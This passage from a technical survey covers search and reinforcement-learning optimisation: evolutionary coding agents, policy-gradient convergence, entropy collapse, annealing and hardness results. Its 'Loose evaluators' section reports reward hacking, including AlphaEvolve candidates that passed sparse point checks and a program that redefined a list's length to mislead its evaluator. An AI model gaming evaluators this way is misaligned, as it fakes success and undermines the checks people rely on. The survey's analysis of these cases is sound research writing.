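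The form of the score also matters. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders and got better and faster results than they could have expected from counting contacts, since a count doesn't change until two cylinders meet. But partial credit can be misleading. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. One of them wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible and considered giving credit for cutting most edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case".

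Other developers have built open-source systems on the same plan. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which uses islands, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) on 16 mathematics and programming tasks. A typical run made a sudden gain and then stayed flat. About 30% of the lines of code the language models added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had already deleted, and this share rose over the course of 118 runs.

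Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned their numerical constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for adjusting a few numbers in few trials. With 24 evaluations each, this matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of the 15 programs they compared. In one geometry task, the run ended with a score of 0.521, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. The searches had therefore missed better solutions that required no new ideas. Longer runs might have found some of these solutions, since these runs lasted only 100 iterations and AlphaEvolve experiments can involve thousands of language model calls over several days.

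### Loose evaluators

A search that makes large, coordinated changes can also find flaws in the evaluator that simpler mutations would almost never reach. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such flaws instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy objective in ways that do not serve the true goal.

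Some loopholes arose because evaluators checked only finitely many points for a condition that should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it only at multiples of 0.1. The function $\cos(20\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at every tested point, although it falls to −1 halfway between them. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on the answers of cheap, unreliable language models.

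AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but a candidate can return something that the evaluator misreads. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. An evaluator that asks such a list for its length can get a false answer. The developers had added a language model that checks each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. It caught many common ones, but reward hacking remained frequent, and participants often had to stop an experiment, repair the evaluator and start again. (Evolutionary algorithms without language models exploit loopholes too, as a later section recounts.)

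A perfect score can be a warning sign. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for functions in algebraic geometry, and some apparently perfect scores came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. The researchers could detect these cases because AlphaEvolve's results were readable.

Even an evaluator without loopholes can give misleading scores if it uses too few tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored solutions to programming contests on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points on the same problem. Such overfitting is estimation error, which a stronger search on the same public tests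 would not necessarily reduce.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, apply mutation and selection to lists of real numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network. One modern version makes $N$ copies of the parameters $\theta$, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each copy and measures the loss $f$ of each. It then updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

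where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this step on average follows the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the average of $f$ over the noisy copies.

Smoothing can remove a local optimum. For the quartic $x^4 - 4x^2 + x$, the smoothed loss is

$$x^4 - (4 - 6\sigma^2)x^2 + x + \text{constant}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed function still has two valleys. With $\sigma = 0.7$, only the left one remains, with its bottom near −0.90. A search that starts at 2 can then cross to the left, and if the engineer gradually reduces the noise, the search can settle at the global minimum near −1.47. However, smoothing can erase a good valley if it is narrow.

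In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune every parameter of multi-billion-parameter language models. They reported less reward hacking than with the reinforcement learning methods they compared. One possible reason is smoothing, because a loophole that works only at precise parameter values adds little to the average score of the model's noisy copies. Smoothing would not protect against a loophole that works over a wide range of parameter values, such as an authoritative tone that a reward model always favours.

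## How reinforcement learning settles on a mediocre policy

A network learning to classify photographs receives the right answer with every example, even if it gave that answer almost no probability. A reinforcement learning agent receives only the reward for the action it took. If it has nearly stopped taking the best action, it gets almost no information about that action and can spend thousands of training steps on a mediocre policy.

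### The gradient for a single choice

Suppose an agent chooses one of three actions, receives a reward and starts again. Its policy has an adjustable number $\theta_a$ for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

The objective is the average reward, $J = \sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. A policy gradient method changes each logit in proportion to the slope of $J$. Raising $\theta_a$ changes $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $-\pi(a)\pi(b)$, so

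$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b) = \pi(a)\,[r(a) - J].$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The table shows one update with a step size of 1 for an agent that nearly always takes a mediocre action. The agent's average reward is 0.5964.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit |
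|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.989 | 0.6 | 0.0036 | +0.00356 |
| Bad | 0.010 | 0.2 | −0.3964 | −0.00396 |
| Best | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.4036 | +0.00040 |

The best action has by far the largest advantage, but the mediocre action's logit rises about nine times as fast. The policy's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the best action becomes even less likely.

The mediocre action beats the average only because the agent sometimes takes the bad one, so its lead over the average shrinks as the bad action becomes rarer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows when the best of three actions starts to gain on the mediocre one. With these rewards, that happens when the best action is half as likely as the bad one. The best action starts out only a tenth as likely as the bad one. Its probability falls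 to about 0.0005 over the first 1,300 steps, and more than 5,000 steps pass before the agent takes it half the time. If the bad action didn't exist and its 1% probability went to the mediocre one, reaching that point would take about 1,270 steps.

These figures assume that the agent knows the exact gradient. In practice it estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts, and a batch of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including an action with probability 0.001. Sampling also makes the outcome depend on early luck. Geodesic, a research group, simulated an agent with two equally good actions and a worse one. Even when the two good actions started out equally likely, runs often drifted towards one of them, because the agent sampled it more at first and each success made it more likely. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this effect. (The same feedback can lock an agent into exploiting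 a faulty reward, as a later section explains.)

### Convergence that can take exponentially long

The mediocre policy above is not a local optimum, since moving probability to the best action always raises the average reward. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges to the global optimum if the policy has a separate logit for each action in each state, training starts from every state with some probability, and the steps are small enough. But the gradient is close to zero for any policy that nearly always takes the same action, even a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow.

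For a single choice, Mei and colleagues showed that the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If all $K$ actions start out equally likely and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most $5K^2/t$, or 0.045 for three actions after 1,000 steps. In the example above, $1/c^2$ is about four million, so the bound is useless for millions of steps, although the agent escapes much sooner.

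Delays can multiply when the agent makes a sequence of choices. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of states with at most three actions in each. Even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities, the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to get close to the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size, $|S|$ the number of states, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Each main state in the chain takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the next three in that sequence take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so the result doesn't tell us how common such delays are.

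A variant called natural policy gradient avoids them by rescaling the gradient. For a softmax policy with separate logits, this removes the factor $\pi(a)$, so each logit changes in proportion to its action's advantage. In the three-action example, the best action's logit would rise 112 times as fast as the mediocre one's. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states. But the agent must know the advantage of every action, including those it hardly ever tries.

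Convergence is also no longer certain when actions share parameters, as they do in a neural network. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) shows that when a policy is trained on records of past decisions and its logits are linear functions of shared parameters, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

### Prompts for which every response earns the same reward

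A language model rarely puts 99% of its probability on one response, but it can still get stuck if all its likely responses earn about the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2024) that the gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the gradient is too, even if the average reward is poor.

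Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which the rewards were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to them. In one of these datasets, the task was to describe a table in a sentence, but the pretrained model often just continued the input text.

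Poor exploration could also explain these results, so Razin and colleagues ran classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over several labels for each input, then for some inputs rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn those labels in a reasonable time, while supervised training, which minimises cross-entropy on the right answers, learned them quickly. Cross-entropy gives a much larger gradient when the right answer is unlikely. In the three-action example, training on the best action as the right answer would raise its logit by $1-\pi(a)$, or 0.999, about 2,500 times the policy gradient's 0.0004.

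A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning helped on the three worst GRUE datasets, while higher learning rates, more random outputs and rewards for randomness did not. For one dataset of questions about stories, Razin and colleagues used 40% of the usual supervised steps and 1% of the examples, and reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. They did not test large models or rewards learned from human feedback.

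Sparse verifiable rewards can cause the same problem. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and each group has eight responses, about 92% of the groups contain no correct answer. Every response in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the reward provides no gradient.

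### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. But accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the language model is likely to produce. A reward model that ranks most pairs wrongly can raise the true reward faster if it scores one good response far above the rest.

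To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also made a compressed version of the stand-in that ranked every pair correctly but left smaller gaps between the scores. The table shows four of the rewards, normalised to a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
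|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. These correlations are rough because they come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers had deliberately made accurate but slow. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

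A compressed reward does not hurt best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the ranking matters. The same reward can therefore work well with one search method and badly with another. It can also work better for one language model than another, because the variance of the reward depends on which responses the model tends to give.

### The collapse of diversity

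Researchers measure the diversity of a language model's outputs by its entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, averaged over the tokens it generates. Entropy is zero if the model always picks the same token in a given context. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), entropy fell sharply early in training in many runs, and performance then levelled off. Performance $R$ followed the formula

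$$R = -a\,e^H + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula predicts a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy runs out. For example, a model whose entropy has fallen from 1 to 0.1 has already made 94% of the gain available between 1 and zero.

Entropy falls when the tokens a model already favours also tend to have larger advantages, because training then makes those tokens even more likely. Cui and colleagues found that this correlation mostly held throughout training.

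The training algorithm can lower entropy further. GRPO and the older method PPO limit how far an update can move a token's probability, often to about 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit mainly restricts increases for rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. The lower limit raises entropy, and adjusting both limits prevented entropy from collapsing in experiments on mathematical reasoning.

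### Does training find new solutions?

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already tends to do, it may not teach the model to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models (the same models before this training) with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts.

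Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and a second 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost a solution. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. According to a 2026 summary of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the distilled model still performed much better than its base model at large $k$. This fits the gradient formula, since the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one would almost never sample.

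*ProRL*, a reply listed among the references of *Poly-EPO* (2026), claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so a "new" solution is one that the base model would not find in any practical number of attempts. Because a network's parameters are shared, practice on easier problems can make the harder solution more likely, so training could still reach it in stages even if short runs do not.

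Pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses will include the right answer about 64% of the time. Programming tasks with thorough tests, or checks of the reasoning itself, therefore provide better evidence at large $k$.

### What exploration remedies have gained

The oldest remedy is to add a bonus of $\tau H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\tau$ sets the bonus's weight. With $\tau = 0.1$ in the three-action example, the mediocre action's logit falls by about 0.0017 in the first step and the best action's rises by 0.0011. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the bonus makes the remaining error shrink exponentially instead of as $1/t$. The search then converges to a policy slightly different from the optimal one, which in this example takes the best action 98% of the time. The bonus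 is less useful in language models because it makes rare responses more likely, and nearly all of them are bad.

In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) instead reduce the influence of actions with negative advantages. When the agent takes the bad action, the ordinary update lowers that action's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the mediocre action gets nearly all of the increase. Without the bad action's contribution, the mediocre action's logit in the example falls by 0.00036, while the best action's still rises by 0.00040. In a similar problem, ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 steps to escape the mediocre policy, and the new method escaped much faster. The theory can fail when actions share parameters, although the method still recovered faster in a test with a small neural network.

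For language models, Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Clip-Cov skips the update for these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. *Recipe*, a guide from the open-source training library verl, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved by about 15% on two sets of difficult competition problems.

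*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) later compared several remedies on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that none was consistently best. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy for the smaller model and KL-Cov for the larger. Another method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes runs in which low entropy was productive and one in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. The formula of Cui and colleagues is therefore not a general law, and raising entropy does not reliably improve performance.

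Clip-Cov can also fail outright. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the larger model's accuracy on the same mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt failed, so most updates had no variation in reward for the model to learn from, and it never recovered.

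## What it costs to find the best solution

Many of the remedies described so far require some knowledge of the task, such as the size of the gap in Jump. Random restarts, simulated annealing and graduated optimisation require much less, and engineers can apply them to almost any loss. The computation they need depends on the shape of the loss and can be enormous.

### Random restarts

The simplest remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. If each start has probability $p$ of landing in the basin of the global optimum, the chance that at least one of $n$ starts lands there is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance takes 29 starts when $p = 0.1$, and about $3/p$ starts when $p$ is small.

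Huang and colleagues' 17-unit students succeeded 13.1% of the time. At that rate, 22 independent starts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success, although adding two units to the student takes much less compute.

The probability $p$ can also shrink exponentially as the problem grows. Suppose a loss is the sum of 20 copies of the quartic, each with its own parameter, and a random start has an even chance of leading to the better valley in each. All 20 parameters end in the better valley about once in a million runs, so a 95% chance of success takes about 3.1 million starts. An engineer who noticed that the parameters don't interact could optimise them separately, with nine starts each.

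Engineers also can't tell from restarts whether the best result so far is the global optimum, unless they know the lowest possible loss. Developers of large language models can't afford to repeat a full training run dozens of times.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing lets the search go uphill occasionally. At each step it proposes a small random move. It always accepts a move that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts high and gradually falls.

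In the quartic, the search must climb about 2.68 to leave the right valley and 5.51 to leave the deeper left one. The rate of crossing is roughly proportional to these factors:

| Temperature | Leaving the right valley | Leaving the left valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000015 | 0.000000000001 |

At high temperatures the search moves easily between valleys but doesn't stay in the better one, and at low temperatures it stays in whichever valley it is already in. The temperature therefore has to fall slowly enough that the search can still move between valleys as it becomes more likely to stay in the better one.

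If escaping the deepest trap requires a climb of $D$, the schedule $T = D/\log t$ makes the crossing factor at step $t$ equal to $1/t$. The sum of these factors, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, grows without limit, so the search always has another chance to escape. If the temperature falls much faster, the sum is finite and the search can stay trapped forever. But on the quartic, this schedule takes about 660,000 steps to reach a temperature of 0.2 and 440 billion to reach 0.1. Engineers usually multiply the temperature by a constant such as 0.99 at each step instead, which lowers it from 1 to 0.1 in 230 steps but no longer guarantees that the search will escape.

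The noise in stochastic gradient descent behaves similarly. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which the time to escape a valley grows as $e^{\Delta/\varepsilon}$, where $\Delta$ is the height of the barrier. The noise level $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size. Doubling the batch size therefore squares the exponential factor, for example from a thousand to a million.

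### Graduated optimisation

Graduated optimisation starts with a smoothed version of the loss that has only one valley. It finds the minimum, uses it as the starting point for a slightly less smooth version, and repeats this until it reaches the original loss. For example, a program can locate an object in a photograph by finding its rough position in a blurred copy, then searching nearby in sharper versions. The method works if each minimum lies in the basin of the next version's global minimum, as happens on the quartic when the noise in an evolution strategy gradually shrinks.

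Smoothing the loss can lead a search to the wrong minimum when the best one lies in a narrow dip. Suppose a flat loss has two bell-shaped dips, one with depth 3 and width 0.1 and the other with depth 2 and width 1. Averaging over normal noise of size $\sigma$ multiplies the depth of a dip of width $s$ by $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the narrow dip is only 0.59 deep, while the wide one is still 1.79 deep, so the search settles in the wide dip. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the narrow dip becomes the deeper one only below about 0.11, and by then a barrier separates the two.

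The distortion grows with the number of parameters, because the factor applies once for each dimension. In ten dimensions, the same noise would leave the narrow dip with less than a millionth of its original depth. Missing a narrow dip isn't always harmful, though, because some dips result only from the particular sample, as in phase retrieval.

### Fitting a network of three units

If a widely held conjecture is true, no method can be fast on every problem. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The conjecture is that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

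In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest study a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every training example correctly.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Suppose someone has to divide the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into two groups without putting 1 and 2 together or 2 and 3 together. The corresponding examples are:

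- negative: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), one for each number;
- positive: (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), one for each forbidden pair, and (0,0,0).

Each hidden unit defines a plane in the input space. Together, the two planes must cut off all the negative points from the origin without cutting off any positive ones. If one plane cut off both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), it would also cut off their sum, (1,1,0), which is positive. The points cut off by each plane therefore give a valid split, here with 1 and 3 in one group and 2 in the other. Six further examples rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the planes. A fast training algorithm would therefore also solve set splitting.

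Training a neural network to a given error may be harder still. Abrahamsen et al., in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, show that it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Researchers expect that problem to lie outside NP, so even checking a solution might take too long.

These results concern the hardest training sets for a fixed network, and a different network may be easy to train on the same data. Blum and Rivest give an example in which the output unit computes the exclusive or of its two inputs. Training this network is NP-complete if the network's inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and a fast algorithm can find its weights.

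### Finding a place to stop

An engineer might settle for any point where gradient descent stops, even a saddle point. If the parameters must stay within a bounded region, such a point always exists, and checking whether a given point qualifies is easy. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that finding one can still be hard, even with only two parameters.

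Fearnley and colleagues relate the task of finding a stopping point to two classes of problems. PLS contains problems that a search can solve by moving to better neighbours until none is left, though this may take exponentially many moves. PPAD contains problems in which a solution must exist because a path with one known end must have another. The best-known PPAD problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Fearnley and colleagues show that finding a stopping point is as hard as any problem that belongs to both classes. If given one problem from each class, a fast algorithm for finding stopping points could solve at least one of the two.

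This hardness appears only when the stopping point must be exponentially precise. If the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and the loss can fall by at most 1 in total, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches a slope below 0.01 within 20,000 steps, ignoring the edges of the region. Each further decimal place multiplies this limit by 100, so two or three decimal places are feasible but 50 are not. Engineers rarely need that much precision, so the result matters less in practice than it may seem.

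Finding a true local minimum is harder. Fearnley and colleagues cite proofs that no fast algorithm can always find one unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, and that even checking whether a point is a local minimum can be intractable.

### When the climb itself takes too long

A population on a fixed fitness landscape can take a very long time to reach even a local peak, though biologists often assume it gets there soon. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) shows this with the NK model, in which $n$ genes each have two versions, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and those of $K$ other genes. If $K = 0$, every gene has a best version and any uphill path takes at most $n$ steps. If $K = 2$, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long.

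Unless every problem in PLS has a fast algorithm, no evolutionary process that a computer can simulate efficiently will quickly reach a local peak on all these landscapes, even with sexual recombination or larger mutations.

Kaznatcheev developed this argument in a 2019 paper in the journal *Genetics*. One of its landscapes, which *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) restates, has a single peak and a short uphill path to it from every start. The population always takes the single mutation that raises fitness most. Each time the construction adds two genes, a walk of $k$ steps becomes one of $2(k+1)$:

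| Genes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the peak | 2 | 6 | 14 | 2,046 | about 2 quadrillion |

The start and the peak differ in only two genes, but the steepest route is a vast detour.

A search that picks its uphill steps differently could avoid this detour. But *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes a landscape on which every uphill path from a particular start is exponentially long. The landscape is a chain of groups of eight bits, in which only neighbouring groups interact. An algorithm that isn't restricted to uphill steps can use this structure to find the global optimum quickly.

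No one knows how often populations evolve on such landscapes. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, the 2019 paper argues that these landscapes are consistent with the slow decline in selection strength seen in long-term experiments. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) also found that on many landscapes, the time adaptation takes grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence. But the largest complete landscape that Kaznatcheev could cite in 2013 covered only six genes, too few to reveal exponential growth.

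### Why parity defeats the gradient

In a parity task, the input is a string of $d$ bits, and the answer is 1 if a hidden subset of them contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. A predictor that has found all but one of the relevant bits is still right only half the time, so finding only some of them does not improve accuracy.

The gradient is therefore almost the same for every hidden subset. Let $h(x)$ be the right answer, $p(x)$ the network's output and $g(x)$ the rate at which the output changes with some weight. For half the squared error, the slope with respect to that weight is

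$$E[(p-h)\,g] = E[p\,g] - E[h\,g].$$

Only the last term depends on the subset. There are $2^d$ possible parity functions, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of $E[h\,g]$ over all parity functions $h$ sum to $E[g^2]$, so the average square is $E[g^2]/2^d$. With 30 bits, $E[h\,g]$ is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of $g$, and distinguishing it from sampling noise takes on the order of a billion examples. With 100 bits, the fraction is about $10^{-15}$, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

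Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for any network architecture. They also trained networks with one hidden layer wide enough to represent every parity function, but at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis to families of targets that are almost pairwise independent.

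The data contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and 110 random examples determine a subset of 100 bits with a probability of at least 99.9%. A computer can then solve the equations almost instantly using school algebra. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the gradients for individual examples also contain this information, so the 2017 result doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. That method might succeed from a carefully designed starting point.

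A more informative objective can also help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on groups of images, each containing a sloping line, to predict whether the number of lines sloping in a given direction was even or odd. With larger groups, networks trained only on the final answer made no progress, even over 20,000 steps. Networks that also learned from a label for each line did far better in 2,500.

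### Hard targets without bad minima

Furman and colleagues show that spurious local minima can't fully explain why gradient descent fails on parity. They study tree tensor networks, which pass inputs up a tree and combine them at each node by multiplying and adding. These networks extend deep linear networks and can also represent logical formulas, including parity. Therefore, under the standard assumption that gradient descent receives gradients with limited precision, running it on the full loss can't learn, in a polynomial number of steps, every target these networks can represent.

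Yet every minimum-norm local minimum of their loss is global if the network can represent the target. A setting of the parameters is minimum-norm if no other setting gives the same function with a smaller sum of squared parameters. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this property if it starts at such a setting, and a penalty on squared parameters moves the parameters towards it. Without the minimum-norm condition, some local minima are not global. In one example, the squared parameters add up to 14, while another setting computes the same function with a total of 8. Even from that minimum, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases.

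Furman and colleagues propose that highly degenerate saddle points cause the difficulty instead. For parity on all $n$ inputs, they examine the point where every weight is ½ and the network treats both answers as equally likely. Near this point, the loss can fall by at most an amount proportional to the distance from it raised to the power $n/2+1$, because all the nodes that read the inputs have to change together with the output node. With 32 inputs the power is 17, and if the loss falls at that rate, starting ten times closer to the saddle makes the escape take about $10^{15}$ times as long. At an ordinary saddle, starting ten times closer would only add a fixed delay.

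They have not proved that these saddles cause the failure, or that training usually passes near them. The saddle result also concerns parity on all the inputs, which is a known function that a suitable network can learn. The hardness result applies only when the parity is on an unknown subset of the inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that neither saddles nor spurious minima explained their failed runs. Their bound limits the information in the gradient at every setting of the parameters, so saddles are probably at most part of the explanation.

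### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for search in 1997. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every function $f$ that assigns scores to the candidates. Let $a$ be any search algorithm that never evaluates the same candidate twice. For any number of evaluations $m$ and any sequence of scores $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the sum

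$$\sum_f P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid f, m, a)$$

is the same for every algorithm $a$. All algorithms therefore have the same average performance over all functions, whatever measure of the observed scores an engineer uses.

The reason is that the scores seen so far give no information about the rest. Among all the functions that match those scores, every possible score is equally common at each untried candidate. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, when searching for low scores, moving downhill loses to moving uphill on as many functions as it wins, if each function is weighted by the size of the win or loss.

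Real objectives are not a uniform sample of all functions. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to give each 20-bit string a score of 0 or 1, and programs shorter than a million bits can compute fewer than one in $2^{48{,}000}$ of them. Nearly all the others are tables of random noise. Engineers write objectives as fairly short programs that often give similar candidates similar scores. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which equality holds for other distributions and concludes that one can't expect them to be met. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

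Wolpert rejects the interpretation that all problems are equally likely, but he warns that a non-uniform distribution does not by itself favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. For example, algebra modulo 2 matches the structure of parity problems and gradient descent doesn't, while the reverse is true for photographs.

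## Why optimising a proxy can harm the true goal

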